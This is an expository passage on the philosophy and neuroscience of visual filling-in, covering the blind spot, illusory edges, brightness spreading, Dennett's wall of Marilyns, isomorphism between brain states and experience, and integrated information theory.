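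Inflation may also be part of the uniformity illusion. In the first session of the tilt experiment, people reported uniformity for 27 per cent of the time that the mixed display was on the screen. In the second session, when truly uniform displays sometimes appeared, this fell to 9 per cent. Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues suggest that seeing real uniformity had made people stricter about what counted as uniform.

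Leniency could make the visitor too ready to say she sees the distant portraits well, but it would not explain why she takes them for Marilyns rather than pictures of somebody else. Her visual system needs information about whose face it is, and on that first glance only the few portraits near the centre of her gaze can provide it.

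## Whether the brain sometimes does supply the missing detail

The visitor's eyes send at least a coarse signal from the portraits at the edge of her view, but one part of each eye sends nothing. This part, the *blind spot*, is where the optic nerve leaves the retina, about 16 degrees from the centre of gaze, and it has no light receptors. Crawford (2004), in *Is What You See What You Get?*, gives its size as about 6 degrees by 4.5. With one eye closed, the visitor would receive no signal from a patch of the wall about 25 centimetres wide and 33 high, an area larger than two portraits, yet she would see no hole in the wallpaper.

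Anyone can find the blind spot by closing one eye, staring at a cross on a sheet of paper and moving the sheet until a dot to one side of the cross disappears. Plain paper seems to take the dot's place. Vision scientists call this *perceptual completion*, which means that a person reports seeing something in a region from which her eye received no such signal. The term describes only her report. Her brain might be doing any of three things:

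- *Neural filling-in*: it produces activity for the missing region, part by part, as if signals had come from there.
- *Labelling*: it has one value, such as "white", that covers the whole region.
- *Ignoring*: it has no representation of the region, and nothing in it registers the lack.

Dennett rejects neural filling-in for the blind spot, but as Pessoa and colleagues point out, he moves between the other two accounts, labelling and ignoring. In a single paragraph he says that the region around the blind spot is "already labeled" and then that the area is "simply neglected", because the brain has never received signals from there and so has no part that expects them or reacts to their absence. The two remarks are compatible if the label belongs to the whole sheet of paper and the brain makes no special provision for the gap. But any effect that comes from the missing region counts against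 ignoring, while it counts against labelling only if it depends on separate activity at different places within the region.

### The headless woman

A stage trick helps explain how a person could see an unbroken sheet of paper because her brain ignores part of it. In 1968 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong discussed an illusion in which a performer puts a black cloth over a woman's head in front of a black background. The audience does not see her head, and so seems to see that she has no head. Armstrong thought people make the same mistake about their own minds. Introspection does not show them that mental states are brain processes, and they take it to show that this is false.

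The theorist whom Dennett criticises makes the reverse mistake. Because a person with one eye closed sees no gap in the paper, he concludes that her brain must represent something where the gap would be. According to Dennett, this mistakes "the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence". She would see a hole only if her brain represented one, and a lack of signals does not do that by itself. In *Living on the Edge*, Dennett (1993) adds that nobody can perceive an edge without representing both sides of it. If her brain represents nothing inside the blind spot, she will not perceive an edge around it.

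Ramachandran and Gregory (1991), in *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, believe in neural filling-in but similarly warn that being unaware of a gap doesn't show that the brain has filled it. People are unaware of the huge gap in their vision behind their heads, and nobody concludes that the brain fills it with visual detail.

### Bars and aftereffects at the blind spot

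The brain could therefore ignore the missing detail, but the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran objected that recordings from neurons were evidence against this. They cited experiments by Fiorani and colleagues (1992) on V1 in monkeys. The part of V1 that maps one eye's blind spot also receives signals from the other eye, so one would expect its cells not to respond when that other eye is closed. About a fifth of the cells responded anyway. Some fired when a bar longer than the blind spot swept across it, but fired weakly or not at all when the bar was on only one side.

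These cells do seem to register that a bar crosses the gap, which would be unexplained if the brain merely ignored the gap. But a label could carry the same information. The psychologist Frank Durgin, commenting on Pessoa and colleagues, points out that Fiorani's group found similar responses when a bar passed behind an object. In such cases people take the bar to continue but don't see a line across the object, so the cells' firing is not enough to make a line visible. The experimenters had also anaesthetised the monkeys, so the animals were not seeing anything at the time.

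Aftereffects allow a test in people who are awake. Murakami (1995) had people watch motion with one eye until it seemed to continue across the blind spot. He then tested the matching place in the other eye's view, where that eye does have receptors. People experienced the usual aftereffect, in which things seem to move the opposite way, although neither eye had received any motion from that place. Cumming and Friend (1980) had earlier used striped patterns that people saw as continuous across the blind spot. The size of the tilt aftereffect suggested that the completed part of the stripes had contributed nothing to it, though completion might still occur at a later stage.

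Murakami's result seems to pass Dennett's test by effects, but Durgin gives a reason for doubt. He and Rebecca Cole studied an aftereffect of texture, in which dots look sparser after a person has stared at a dense pattern. They found it for textures that seemed to cover the blind spot. They then showed the two eyes competing images, which stopped people from seeing the texture there. The aftereffect was almost as strong as before, so it did not depend on completion. It might have come from neurons whose *receptive fields* (the areas of the view to which they respond) are large enough to take in the real texture on both sides of the blind spot. Durgin suspects that the same is true of motion.

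The evidence about bars makes it unlikely that ignoring alone explains the blind spot in general. But none of these experiments shows that the brain produces separate activity for each part of the blind spot.

### A grey square that disappears

To observe completion as it happened, Ramachandran and Gregory created a temporary blind area in people with normal sight. Four people looked steadily at a point about 6 degrees to one side of a small grey square. The rest of the screen twinkled with spots of the same average brightness as the square. After about five seconds, the square vanished from view and people saw twinkling in its place. The twinkling often seemed to spread inward over two or three seconds.

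Ramachandran and Gregory took this gradual change as a sign that the brain was actively creating a representation of the twinkle, and they had other evidence. When they put a small red spot in the middle of the vanished square, people saw it at once, with twinkling all around it. If the brain had merely been ignoring the square, people might have been unable to decide what surrounded the spot. And when the whole screen turned uniform grey, people went on seeing a twinkling patch for about 2.4 seconds where the square had been.

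Ignoring the missing detail can hardly explain why anyone would see twinkling on a blank screen, but a label meaning "twinkling" could. The lingering patch may also have a separate cause. Ramachandran and Gregory recognised that the twinkling might leave the surrounding area in an adapted state that then induced twinkling in the patch, though they doubted that this process would be very different from the original filling-in. Hardage and Tyler (1995) found that the two effects respond differently to changes in the display's size and timing, which suggests that they have different mechanisms.

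If the brain uses labels here, it needs more than one for each region. In another of Ramachandran and Gregory's displays, black spots twinkled on a pink surround, while black spots moved sideways inside a grey square. The pink filled the square after 2.8 seconds on average, and the twinkling after 4.1. In between, people saw the square's own spots moving across a pink background that was not there. A single label meaning "more of the same" would have changed the colour and texture together.

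In his commentary on Pessoa and colleagues, Dennett replied to evidence of this kind by arguing that the eyes rarely stay still for more than about 200 milliseconds, so an effect that takes several seconds of steady looking cannot be part of ordinary vision. He allowed that the effect might still reveal something about the first 100 milliseconds of a glance, but said that drawing such a conclusion would require great caution.

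The neuroscientist Peter De Weerd, commenting on the same article, argued instead that most of the delay is the time the square's border takes to fade, and that the surroundings then fill the square quickly. If so, ordinary vision could use the fast process within a single glance. Ramachandran and Gregory had evidence that the border matters. Once the square had filled in, they replaced it with a slightly smaller one in the same place. People saw the new square clearly, and it took another 2.3 seconds to disappear, although its whole area had already been full of twinkling. But they also observed that the twinkling itself took two or three seconds to move inwards, which is harder to reconcile with a fast process.

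De Weerd and colleagues (1995) also looked for the neurons involved. People watched a texture with a hole in it, 8 degrees from where they were looking. The hole took longer to fill in the wider it was, over a range of 1 to 12.8 degrees. The experimenters then showed the same patterns to two awake monkeys and recorded from cells whose receptive fields were centred on the hole. In visual areas V2 and V3, some cells at first fired less than they did for a texture without a hole. Their firing then climbed to about the same level over the next few seconds, and this climb took about as long as people needed to see the hole fill in.

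This is better evidence for neural filling-in than anything from the blind spot, because the cells responded to the place where the texture was missing and their firing changed at the right time. But the monkeys did not report what they saw, and De Weerd himself wanted experiments that compared reports and firing in the same animal on each trial. The activity also might not be new. Ramachandran and Gregory suggested that cells with large receptive fields may already be responding to the surroundings, and that the brain attributes those responses to the square once the cells that signal the border tire.

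Crawford sides with Dennett and argues that even the neurological evidence one can plausibly imagine would fail to show that filling-in is perceptual rather than conceptual. That may be true if the question is whether completion should count as seeing. But, as Dennett accepted, recordings can provide evidence about whether a brain has one value for a region or a value for each part of it. *Ships in the night* (1996), a discussion of Churchland and Ramachandran's dispute with Dennett, traces several weaknesses in Dennett's work to his attempt to combine a philosophy of persons with a science of their parts. Claims about the person and claims about the parts are easy to confuse here, because people use "filled in" to describe both how the square looks and what the neurons do.

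### Edges that are not on the page

Completion can also add an edge. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out sit at the corners of an invisible triangle. People see a white triangle on top of the discs, with sharp sides and a surface brighter than the page, although the page is equally white everywhere. Some psychologists had explained such figures by saying that the visual system forms something like a hypothesis that a triangle is there, which makes sense of the discs.

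Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues (1984) recorded from V2 in alert monkeys and found that almost half the cells they examined responded to illusory edges as well as to real ones. A typical cell did not respond to only two or three lines but fired more strongly as the experimenters added more, so it was not just responding to the ends of the nearby lines. With another figure, in which notches in dark shapes suggested an edge between them, the response weakened as the notches moved apart and almost disappeared when only one was left. People stop seeing the edge under much the same conditions.

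Illusory edges also pass Dennett's test by effects. Paradiso and colleagues (1989) found that staring at tilted illusory lines produces a tilt aftereffect in real ones. The effect was weaker than when people stared at real lines and then looked at illusory ones. This difference makes sense if V2 cells respond to both kinds of line and most V1 cells respond only to real ones.

Ignoring the gaps between the discs cannot explain any of this, because it would not produce a signal for an edge there. The argument against labelling is less direct. Each V2 cell responds to only a small part of the view, so the side of a large triangle probably involves many cells, each signalling a piece of the edge. A single label for the whole triangle would not make those cells respond unless something used the label to drive them, and that would be a form of neural filling-in.

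The colour inside such figures may depend on a separate process from the one that produces their edges. In neon colour spreading, the pink glow usually stops at an illusory edge, but Watanabe and Sato (1989) found conditions in which colour spread without one. Takeichi and colleagues (1992) divided the figure between the two eyes and found that the colour no longer spread, which suggests that part of the process happens before the signals from the two eyes combine. The finding that colour can spread without an illusory edge fits Dennett's proposal that separate circuits find the region and label its colour, but it fits equally well with a process that spreads colour across the region.

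Greg Davis and Jon Driver found that visible completion affects attention. They showed people a white bar with a grey segment on each side and changed only the bar's apparent depth. When the bar looked nearer, people saw a grey ellipse passing behind it. When it looked further away, they saw a transparent grey ellipse in front that tinted the bar. A sudden change in the segments drew attention to the region between them only when that region looked grey. The brain therefore treated the two kinds of completion differently, though a label such as "grey surface here" could also direct attention to the whole region.

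### Does brightness spread?

Most cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, not to uniform areas, so it is not obvious why a plain disc looks bright all the way to its middle. Krauskopf (1963) showed people a green disc inside a red ring and kept the border between them at a fixed place on the retina, even when the eye moved. The border faded, and people saw one large red disc, although the light from its middle was still green. The colour people see in a surface evidently depends a good deal on what happens at its edges.

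A signal may start at the edge and spread inwards until another edge stops it. Alternatively, the visual system may measure the difference at the edge and assign the result to the whole region, which is a form of labelling. Dennett had said it would be impressive if experiments showed colour spreading slowly. Paradiso and Nakayama (1991) ran a similar experiment on brightness, in which they tried to interrupt the spread before it finished.

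In one experiment, a bright disc appeared and then a pattern of thin lines, each for 16 milliseconds. When the lines came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, a large area in the middle of the disc looked much darker. Later lines made little difference. A thin ring inside the disc made the area within the ring look dark, as though the ring had blocked something moving inward. The further the lines were from the disc's edge, the later they had to appear to have their greatest effect.

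These delays suggest that brightness travels inwards at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, or roughly 7 to 9 milliseconds per degree. At that speed, it would need 20 to 28 milliseconds to reach the middle of a disc 6 degrees wide, and twice as long for a disc 12 degrees wide. Labelling takes time too, but Pessoa and colleagues see no reason why it should be subject to the same sort of delay. In painting by numbers, it takes no longer to write a number in a large shape than in a small one.

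Another possible explanation is that the visual system has to find a region's boundary before it can label the region, and a longer boundary may take longer to find. But the label would then arrive everywhere at once, so lines that interrupted the process should darken the whole disc rather than just its middle. The psychologist Talis Bachmann, in another commentary on Pessoa and colleagues, compared apparent spreading to two alarm clocks ringing in neighbouring rooms. The ringing has not travelled between them, because somebody set both clocks. Similarly, a process elsewhere in the brain might activate the cells for the rim of the disc and then those for the middle. The activity would still occur part by part, even though it had not spread.

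Experiments with slowly changing light give similar results. A constant grey patch seems to darken when its surroundings lighten, and vice versa. De Valois and colleagues (1986) alternated the surroundings between light and dark and found that the patch's apparent changes became much weaker at around 2.5 cycles per second, although people could easily see real changes in the patch at higher rates. Rossi and Paradiso (1996) found that larger areas needed slower alternation for the apparent changes to be seen, as one would expect if a signal from the edge had to reach the middle before the surroundings changed again.

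Dennett's objection about timing has little force for a small disc, because brightness would cross it well within a single glance, but it might matter for very large surfaces. The middle of a blank wall the size of the visitor's is about 23 degrees from the ceiling and the floor, so at the measured speeds brightness would take 150 to 210 milliseconds to reach it. That is nearly as long as the eyes stay still, yet blank walls don't look dark in the middle at each new glance. Either the signal travels faster over large areas, or something other than spreading from the edges produces the brightness there.

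Filled-in colour can also affect what people detect. A yellow background makes people less sensitive to flicker in a small blue light. Piantanida (1985) used the fading of a fixed border to make yellow fill a physically dark region, and this filled-in yellow reduced sensitivity as much as real yellow light did. Nerger and colleagues (1993), however, found that filled-in colour changed which light people judged to be neither reddish nor greenish, but did not change how bright a flash had to be for people to detect it. They concluded that filled-in colour affects a later stage of colour processing but not the first.

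In his commentary, Dennett accepted that Pessoa and colleagues had corrected some of his errors, which he put down to ignorance of earlier work. He also accepted that various kinds of filling-in seem to occur in the brain, but he still denied that filling-in is needed to give the brain something that matches the experience.

### Looking for filled-in colour in the cortex

If brightness or colour spreads across a map of the visual field, we should be able to find the activity in the middle of the region. In anaesthetised cats, Rossi and colleagues (1996) found that a significant proportion of V1 cells seemed to follow apparent brightness. When the surroundings alternated, these cells responded most at slow rates and less as the rate rose above one cycle per second. The illusion weakens in much the same way in people.

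Later work makes this harder to interpret. Von der Heydt, Friedman and Zhou (2003) recorded from V1 and V2 in monkeys watching a display like Krauskopf's. Cells that responded to the disc's surface colour kept signalling its physical colour, while the signals from cells that responded to its border weakened. Weakening border signals therefore seem to be part of the cause of filling-in, as De Weerd proposed, but the surface cells in V1 and V2 did not signal the filled-in colour.

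Cornelissen and colleagues (2006) used brain scans to look for filled-in brightness and colour in people. They changed the surroundings of a constant patch so that the patch seemed to change, and found no matching change in activity in the parts of V1 and V2 that map its interior. Responses to edges extended further than one might expect, and they suggested that cells other researchers had described as responding to brightness were instead responding to distant edges. This could also explain the responses recorded in Rossi's cats. However, a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it could miss a small group of cells that did follow the illusion.

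Hong and Tong (2017) found some evidence of filling-in at later stages of visual processing. People stared at a star with red and cyan points, which left an afterimage. When an outline then enclosed the afterimages of one colour, that colour seemed to fill the star's colourless centre. A decoder could identify the colour people were seeing from activity in any of the areas V1 to V4. But the patterns for filled-in and real colours were similar enough for the decoder to generalise from one to the other only in V3 and V4. A filled-in colour may therefore affect V3 and V4, but not V1, in much the same way as a real colour. The decoding results do not show whether those areas had a separate value for each part of the star or one value for all of it.

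The evidence for neural filling-in is strongest for illusory edges. Cells in V2 respond to these edges even though they are not on the page, and viewing them produces a tilt aftereffect. The timing of brightness perception also favours filling-in, but recordings conflict on whether the activity occurs in V1 and V2. Dennett was wrong if he meant that the brain never supplies anything for a missing region, but in many cases of colour and texture it may just label the region instead of filling it in.

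### From brightness to portraits

A brain that fills in brightness could not fill in Marilyns just by doing more of the same. Brightness needs only one value for the whole region, and that value can spread inwards from the edge. A portrait has different values at different places, and their arrangement makes it a portrait of Marilyn. If the brightness of her hair and face simply spread into the next portrait's space, the result would be a smear. To make a copy, the brain would have to send the value for each part of the face to the corresponding part of the next one. That is a different operation, and we would need separate evidence that the brain performs it.

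The visual system can continue some patterns across the blind spot. When Ramachandran and Gregory surrounded the blind spot with a broad red ring, people saw a plain red disc. When they added several thin rings around it, people saw rings in the blind spot instead, so what appears there depends on more than the adjacent colour. Kawabata found that concentric circles looked complete across the blind spot only if there were more than three of them. But rings and stripes follow a simple rule, so the visible part shows where the rest should go. To continue a wall of Marilyns, the visual system would have to recognise and repeat the face.

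The blind spot also differs from the edge of the visitor's view because no signals from the eye contradict what appears there. Her eyes receive light from the distant portraits, and copies would have to replace or override the resulting signals. In the vanished square, by contrast, a real red spot immediately displaced the twinkling where the spot appeared.

One of Ramachandran and Gregory's experiments comes close to the wallpaper case. They placed the grey square on a page of printed text, and after a while text seemed to fill the square. All four people reported seeing letters there, but none could read them or see which letters they were. If completion works the same way on the visitor's wall, it could give her "more portraits" in the blind spot without supplying any additional faces.

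## Whether a brain state must share the structure of the experience

To infer hundreds of Marilyn-representations from an experience of hundreds of Marilyns, a theorist needs the further premise that a brain state matches the experience it supports part for part. Such a match is an *isomorphism*. Two things are isomorphic if their parts can be paired one to one, with none left over, so that parts of one are related in a certain way exactly when their partners are related in a corresponding way. For example, a seating plan is isomorphic to a dinner party if it has one name for each guest and two names are side by side exactly when those guests sit side by side.

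Isomorphic things have the same number of parts. If the visitor's experience has 400 portraits as its parts and her brain state is isomorphic to it, then her brain state also has 400 parts, and the inference Dennett attacked is valid. Scientists have had reasons since the nineteenth century to accept that brain states are isomorphic to experiences, or something close to that.

### From Mach to Teller

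The physicist Ernst Mach stated a strong version of the view that a brain state must share the structure of the experience. In an 1865 passage that Pessoa and colleagues quote, he wrote that every mental event has a physical counterpart, and that if psychological analysis finds several qualities in a mental process, there are just as many corresponding physical processes. If so, one could count the parts of a brain state by counting the qualities of the experience.

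In 1896 the psychologist G. E. Müller proposed five "psychophysical axioms" as a guide for inferring neural processes from experience. According to the second, equalities, similarities and differences between perceptions correspond to the same relations between neural states. This axiom concerns how whole states compare, so it does not determine how many parts any of them has.

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, proposed in 1920 what he later called the principle of isomorphism. He held that the organisation of an experience and the underlying physiological facts "have the same structure". In his view, spatial relations in the visual field correspond to functional relations among brain processes, not to distances inside the brain, so he was not claiming that the brain contains a picture. The match is topological, like that between the London Underground and its map, which correctly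 shows which stations are adjacent on a line but distorts the distances between them. Köhler left colour and brightness out of the principle. According to one interpreter, he regarded it as a hypothesis that needed repeated testing.

Even a map that distorts distances has a mark for every station. Similarly, a theorist who rejects the idea of an inner picture may still believe that every portrait the visitor sees has its own counterpart in her brain.

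The vision scientist Davida Teller examined the assumptions her colleagues use to reason from neurons to perception. She called them *linking propositions* and sorted them into five families: identity, similarity, mutual exclusivity, simplicity and analogy. Reasoning by analogy holds roughly that if a physiological process "looks like" a perceptual one, it explains it. For example, if a graph of a cell's firing has the same shape as a graph of how bright a patch looks, a scientist will suspect that the cell is a major cause of the apparent brightness. Teller treated this as a guide to where to look, not as a valid deduction. The vision scientist Christopher Tyler gave a counterexample to the deduction in a commentary on Pessoa and colleagues. Brain scanners measure blood flow, which can closely parallel what people see, but nobody thinks that the blood carries the percept.

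### The demand for a final matching stage

Dejan Todorović (1987) used an illusion called the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect to argue for a match between the structure of a brain state and that of the experience. Two rectangles lie side by side and reflect the same amount of light, except in a narrow strip along their common border, where the left one gradually gets lighter towards the border and the right one gets darker. People see the whole left rectangle as lighter than the whole right one.

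The response of the retina probably follows the light, so cells that respond to the middles of the two rectangles are equally active although the middles look different. To explain the difference, Todorović proposed that the activity of some later group of neurons has the same shape as the experience, with one level across the left rectangle, a lower level across the right one and a step between them. Visual scientists use the term *bridge locus* for the neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of what a person sees.

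Pessoa and colleagues do not object to looking for such neurons, but they reject *analytic isomorphism*, the doctrine that an explanation of perception is adequate only if it includes a final stage in the brain where neural activity matches the experience. One of their reasons is that the brain may have no final stage, since visual areas send signals back and forth and large networks of neurons briefly coordinate their activity. Another is that even if every perceptual state is a neural state, the same kind of perceptual state might occur in different kinds of neural state, and there is no reason to expect all of them to share the structure of the experience.

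Pessoa and colleagues also point out that responses at borders can carry enough information to work out how the areas between them should look. Suppose four grey patches in a row reflect 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of light. The light doubles at each border, so cells that respond to contrast send the same signal at all three. Multiplying the three ratios shows that the last patch reflects 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much light as the first, and no cell needs to respond to the middle of any patch. Some process must combine the signals, since no single border shows how light the last patch is. They suggest that filling in the patches may be an efficient way to do this, and that the brain may even produce something like an image of lightness because it helps to guide action, though they deny that the brain has to do either.

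Todorović replied that this criticism no longer applies if "must be" is changed to "are". Isomorphism is then an ordinary hypothesis that experiments can refute, and he thought it was a better one than Dennett's. He argued that labelling isn't a theory of what neurons do until somebody explains what happens to the neurons that respond to the two rectangles when the brain "labels" one as lighter. This is a fair complaint, because Dennett left the neural details almost entirely open.

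Todorović also argued that scientists have made great discoveries by reasoning from experience to neurons. Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz worked out properties of the eye's colour receptors from how people match mixtures of light. People see light and dark bands, now called Mach bands, where brightness changes, and Mach inferred from them that neighbouring cells in the retina inhibit one another.

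Pessoa and colleagues draw a different lesson from Mach's discovery. If inhibition between neighbouring cells fully explained the bands, they should be strongest at sharp edges, but people see them only where the light changes gradually. Researchers overlooked this discrepancy for more than a hundred years, according to Pessoa and colleagues because the bands so closely resembled recordings from the retina that the resemblance seemed to explain them.

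The inference about colour receptors is more secure, but it depends on which lights people can tell apart, not on a resemblance. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow, another commentator, turned this kind of reasoning into a linking proposition that he considered irrefutable. If a person can reliably distinguish two stimuli, then some analysis of the signals they cause in her nervous system could distinguish them at least as reliably, because information can be lost on its way through the brain but not created. So if the visitor can tell a wall of Marilyns from a wall of Elvises, her brain must be in a different state in each case, but the difference could be as small as one label.

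### Van Gulick's objection

Van Gulick (1998), in *Analytical isomorphism and Marilyn Monroe*, objected that analytic isomorphism is easy to reject only in an unnecessarily strong form. A bridge locus need not be one place in the brain, or the same place every time. If materialism is true, then whenever somebody sees something, some neural state, local or widespread, is sufficient to produce the experience, and we can call that state the bridge locus. To explain the experience, we need to map its features onto features of the state. Otherwise, he wrote, the link between them would be "brute and inexplicable if not downright magical".

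The mapped features need not be alike, so position in the scene need not correspond to position in the brain. But Van Gulick recognised that if any mapping counts as an isomorphism, the doctrine becomes trivial. He thought one must at least be able to divide both the experience and the neural state into elements, and match the relations among the elements of one to the relations among the elements of the other.

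Pessoa and colleagues accepted most of this. They had meant to attack the requirement of a pictorial match, and they agreed that explanations of perception will usually involve a more abstract mapping. They added that a neural state produces an experience only when it is properly connected to the rest of the nervous system, the body and the environment, so one cannot explain perception entirely in neural terms. Another commentator, Steven Lehar, did hold the pictorial view, arguing that seeing space requires a fully three-dimensional model in the brain.

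Van Gulick is right that an explanation needs some mapping, but the mapping need not be one to one. The small file from the earlier example stores one portrait and a rule for repeating it in 20 rows of 20. We can explain every feature of the printed wall from this file, even though it does not have 400 parts. The stored portrait determines what each face looks like, and the arithmetic in the rule determines the number of faces and their positions. If Van Gulick would call this an isomorphism, then isomorphism does not require a part for each portrait; otherwise, an explanation can do without isomorphism.

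Van Gulick also asked which neural representations a person needs to be conscious of a fully detailed wall of Marilyns. He believes that conscious states have a distinctive way of presenting things, and he took the wallpaper as a challenge to people who share this belief, because they have to allow for the gaps in experience. Pessoa and colleagues, including Noë, answered that we can be conscious of such a wall without representing all its detail, because we can look at whatever we want to inspect.

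In his commentary, Dennett denied that he accepted isomorphism. He thought there was something illusory about seeing the wallpaper because ordinary people tacitly accept isomorphism and it misleads them. He called this "a theorist's illusion" but added that "we are all theorists". Pessoa and colleagues replied that people looking at a wall have beliefs about the wall, not about their brains. That seems right for everyday looking, but a person who starts to wonder how she sees the wall may well make the mistake Dennett describes.

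### Integrated information theory

The most ambitious modern case for a one-to-one match comes from *integrated information theory* (IIT), associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) start from experience, which they describe as a structure of *distinctions*, such as a book, a hand or a region of space, and the relations that bind them, such as the hand being on the book. They conjecture that each distinction and relation has exactly one counterpart in the causal structure of the part of the brain that supports consciousness.

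In the brain, a distinction is a cause and an effect that a set of units, such as neurons, specifies together. This cause and effect must not be reducible to what smaller sets specify separately. Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap.

In 2019 Haun and Tononi used this idea to explain why visual space feels extended. When we look at a page, we can pick out regions of any size, which IIT calls *spots*. Each spot contains smaller spots, lies within larger ones, and overlaps its neighbours. Two overlapping spots together form a larger spot. A grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, has a causal structure with the same relations. In the simple models that *Integrated information theory* (2026) discusses, each unbroken group of units corresponds to one region of visual space, while a group with gaps has no counterpart of its own.

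Five units in a row, A to E, form 15 unbroken groups: five of one unit, four of two, three of three, two of four and one of five. The groups BCD and CDE, for example, overlap in the group CD and together make up the group BCDE. So five units provide counterparts for 15 regions and for the ways those regions contain and overlap one another.

The argument for this view is that the extendedness of space needs an explanation as much as colour or pain does. A label meaning "wide" might explain why a person says a wall is wide, but defenders of IIT think it would not explain why the wall feels spread out, with each place at some distance from every other. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi compare a grid with a map-like network that has no connections between neighbours. The two networks are equivalent in what they represent and in how they guide action and fixate a target, but according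 to IIT, only the grid can account for how space feels.

For the wallpaper, this implies that the visitor's brain would need far more counterparts than there are portraits on the wall. A grid with just one unit for each portrait would have 20 × 20 = 400 units. It would contain 20 × 21 ÷ 2 = 210 unbroken runs of columns and 210 of rows, so the rectangular groups alone would number 44,100. But these are counterparts of regions of space, not of Marilyns, and she would need them for a blank wall too. According to Grasso and colleagues, things in view make salient the spots that were already there.

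IIT's explanation of the Marilyn case depends on its account of objects, which is still under development. Grasso and colleagues propose that experiencing an object involves binding a particular configuration of features to a general concept, as when a reader experiences a particular mark as an S. If the visitor experiences 400 separate portraits, each as a particular Marilyn, then the causal structure in her brain must include 400 such configurations, and a single label meaning "more Marilyns" would not be enough. If she experiences a few clear portraits and a stretch of similar shapes, the structure needs to include only a few configurations and something that corresponds to the stretch.

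IIT would therefore make the inference from experience to brain valid, but it would not imply that her brain contains hundreds of copies side by side. Distinctions belong to sets of units, and these sets can overlap. Nine units have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible non-empty sets, so in principle nine neurons might specify more than 400 distinctions. Some of these neurons could be silent, because in IIT a silent neuron that could have fired still contributes to the causal structure.

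The inference would also be only as reliable as people's descriptions of their experience, because IIT begins with introspection. Grasso and colleagues chose space partly because people can attend to a region and find its parts. This is easy with a page held in front of them but much harder with portraits at the edge of vision. Grasso and colleagues also acknowledge that working out a system's full causal structure still takes too much computation, so nobody can yet check whether the structure in a brain matches the experience.

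### Matching relations without matching parts

*Structuralists* make a weaker claim, close to Müller's second axiom, that relations among experiences mirror relations among neural states. For example, people judge orange to be more like red than like blue, so the neural state for orange should be closer to the state for red than to the state for blue, on some suitable measure. Grasso and colleagues describe the Qualia Structure paradigm, a research programme that uses people's similarity judgements to chart such relations.

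This does not require a state to have a separate part for each thing a person sees. Suppose one group of neurons in the visitor's brain fires faster the more pictures there are on a wall, and another fires faster the less the pictures look like Marilyn. A wall of hundreds of Marilyns produces rates of 40 and 10, a wall with half as many Marilyns produces 20 and 10, and a wall of hundreds of Elvises produces 40 and 50. The states for the two Marilyn walls are 20 apart, those for the larger Marilyn wall and the Elvis wall are 40 apart, and those for the smaller Marilyn wall and the Elvis wall are about 45 apart (the square root of 20² + 40²). If the visitor finds the two Marilyn walls most alike, and the smaller Marilyn wall and the Elvis wall least alike, her judgements are in the same order as the distances, even though each neural state consists of only two values when she sees hundreds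 of pictures.

She also sees relations within a single wall, such as that one portrait is to the left of another. A structuralist can deal with some of these by comparing whole experiences. If a wall with a moustached portrait on the far left looks different from one with it on the far right, the neural states have to differ too. One label for the wall and one entry for the position of the moustached portrait would be enough to produce that difference.

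The commentator Pishva suggested weakening the match in another way, by replacing isomorphism with *homomorphism*. In a homomorphism, several parts of the experience can correspond to one part of the brain state, as long as the relations between the parts are preserved. Pessoa and colleagues found the idea interesting but noted that Pishva gave no clear example from vision. The wallpaper can serve as one. Suppose one group of neurons stands for the ten left-hand columns of portraits and another for the ten right-hand columns. If one portrait is no further right than another, then the half of the wall its neurons stand for is no further right than the other portrait's half. All 400 portraits map onto two groups of neurons and this relation is preserved, but the order of two portraits in the same half is lost. If the visitor can tell which of those two is further left, then by Barlow's principle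 her brain must have some further information.

There may still be good reasons for brains to have maps with many parts. Tyler suggested that isomorphism is efficient, though not necessary, because placing neurons for neighbouring parts of the scene next to each other keeps their connections short. This would explain why the visual system has so many maps, even if seeing does not require one.

### Seeing objects that the brain does not represent

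Barkasi and Openshaw, in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, go to the opposite extreme from IIT. They argue that a person can experience an object that her brain does not represent. They use "representation" to mean a detachable stand-in. The brain activity that occurs when Penny looks at a pencil represents the pencil if it would still stand for a pencil when none was there, as in a dream.

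Their main example is a group of about ten things in plain view. Sam watches the balls scatter at the start of a game of pool, and it seems natural to say that he sees every one. Barkasi and Openshaw argue as follows:

1. Sam's visual system has a separate representation of each ball only if it is tracking each ball through changes.
2. It is not tracking each ball, because people can track only about four or five objects at once.
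3. So it does not have a separate representation of each ball.

The evidence for the second premise comes from experiments by Zenon Pylyshyn and others, in which people try to track several identical objects moving among other objects. Pylyshyn tentatively drew a similar conclusion about experience. Barkasi and Openshaw's other example is a sound that a person attributes to the wrong object, as when an audience hears a ventriloquist but takes the voice to be the dummy's. They think people in such cases still hear the real source.

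One proposal is that a person can experience an object if her neural activity carries information that reveals it to her, even if that information could not stand in for the object in its absence. On this view, reproducing someone's brain activity without the objects would not always reproduce her experience.

The first premise is the doubtful one. If Sam loses track of a ball, his visual system has failed to connect the ball he sees now with one he saw earlier, but it might still have represented each ball separately at each moment. Barkasi and Openshaw reply that sensitivity to change is what matters, and that in human vision only the representations involved in tracking are sensitive to change. But studies of change blindness suggest that people can store an object's details and still fail to notice a change in it.

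Their definition of representation is also demanding. The more modest definition requires only variation that the rest of the system uses, so by that definition Sam's brain could represent all ten balls without having ten detachable stand-ins.

Barkasi and Openshaw set peripheral vision aside, so their argument does not apply to most of the visitor's wall. If it works for the portraits near the centre of her gaze, she can see each of them without a dedicated representation of each. That would be another reason not to infer hundreds of representations from what she sees. But it would not show that her brain responds to all the portraits together, since separate activity could still carry the information about each one.

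### What evidence would separate these views

Recordings can test for a pictorial match in particular cases. Pessoa and colleagues thought that the evidence they reviewed favoured such a match for brightness but not for texture. For the wallpaper, a more informative experiment would be to disrupt only the neurons that respond to one distant portrait while the visitor looked at the wall. If her experience depended on separate activity for each portrait, she should see that portrait change or disappear while the others stayed the same. If it depended on a label for the whole region, she might notice nothing, but disrupting the label should affect all the distant portraits at once.

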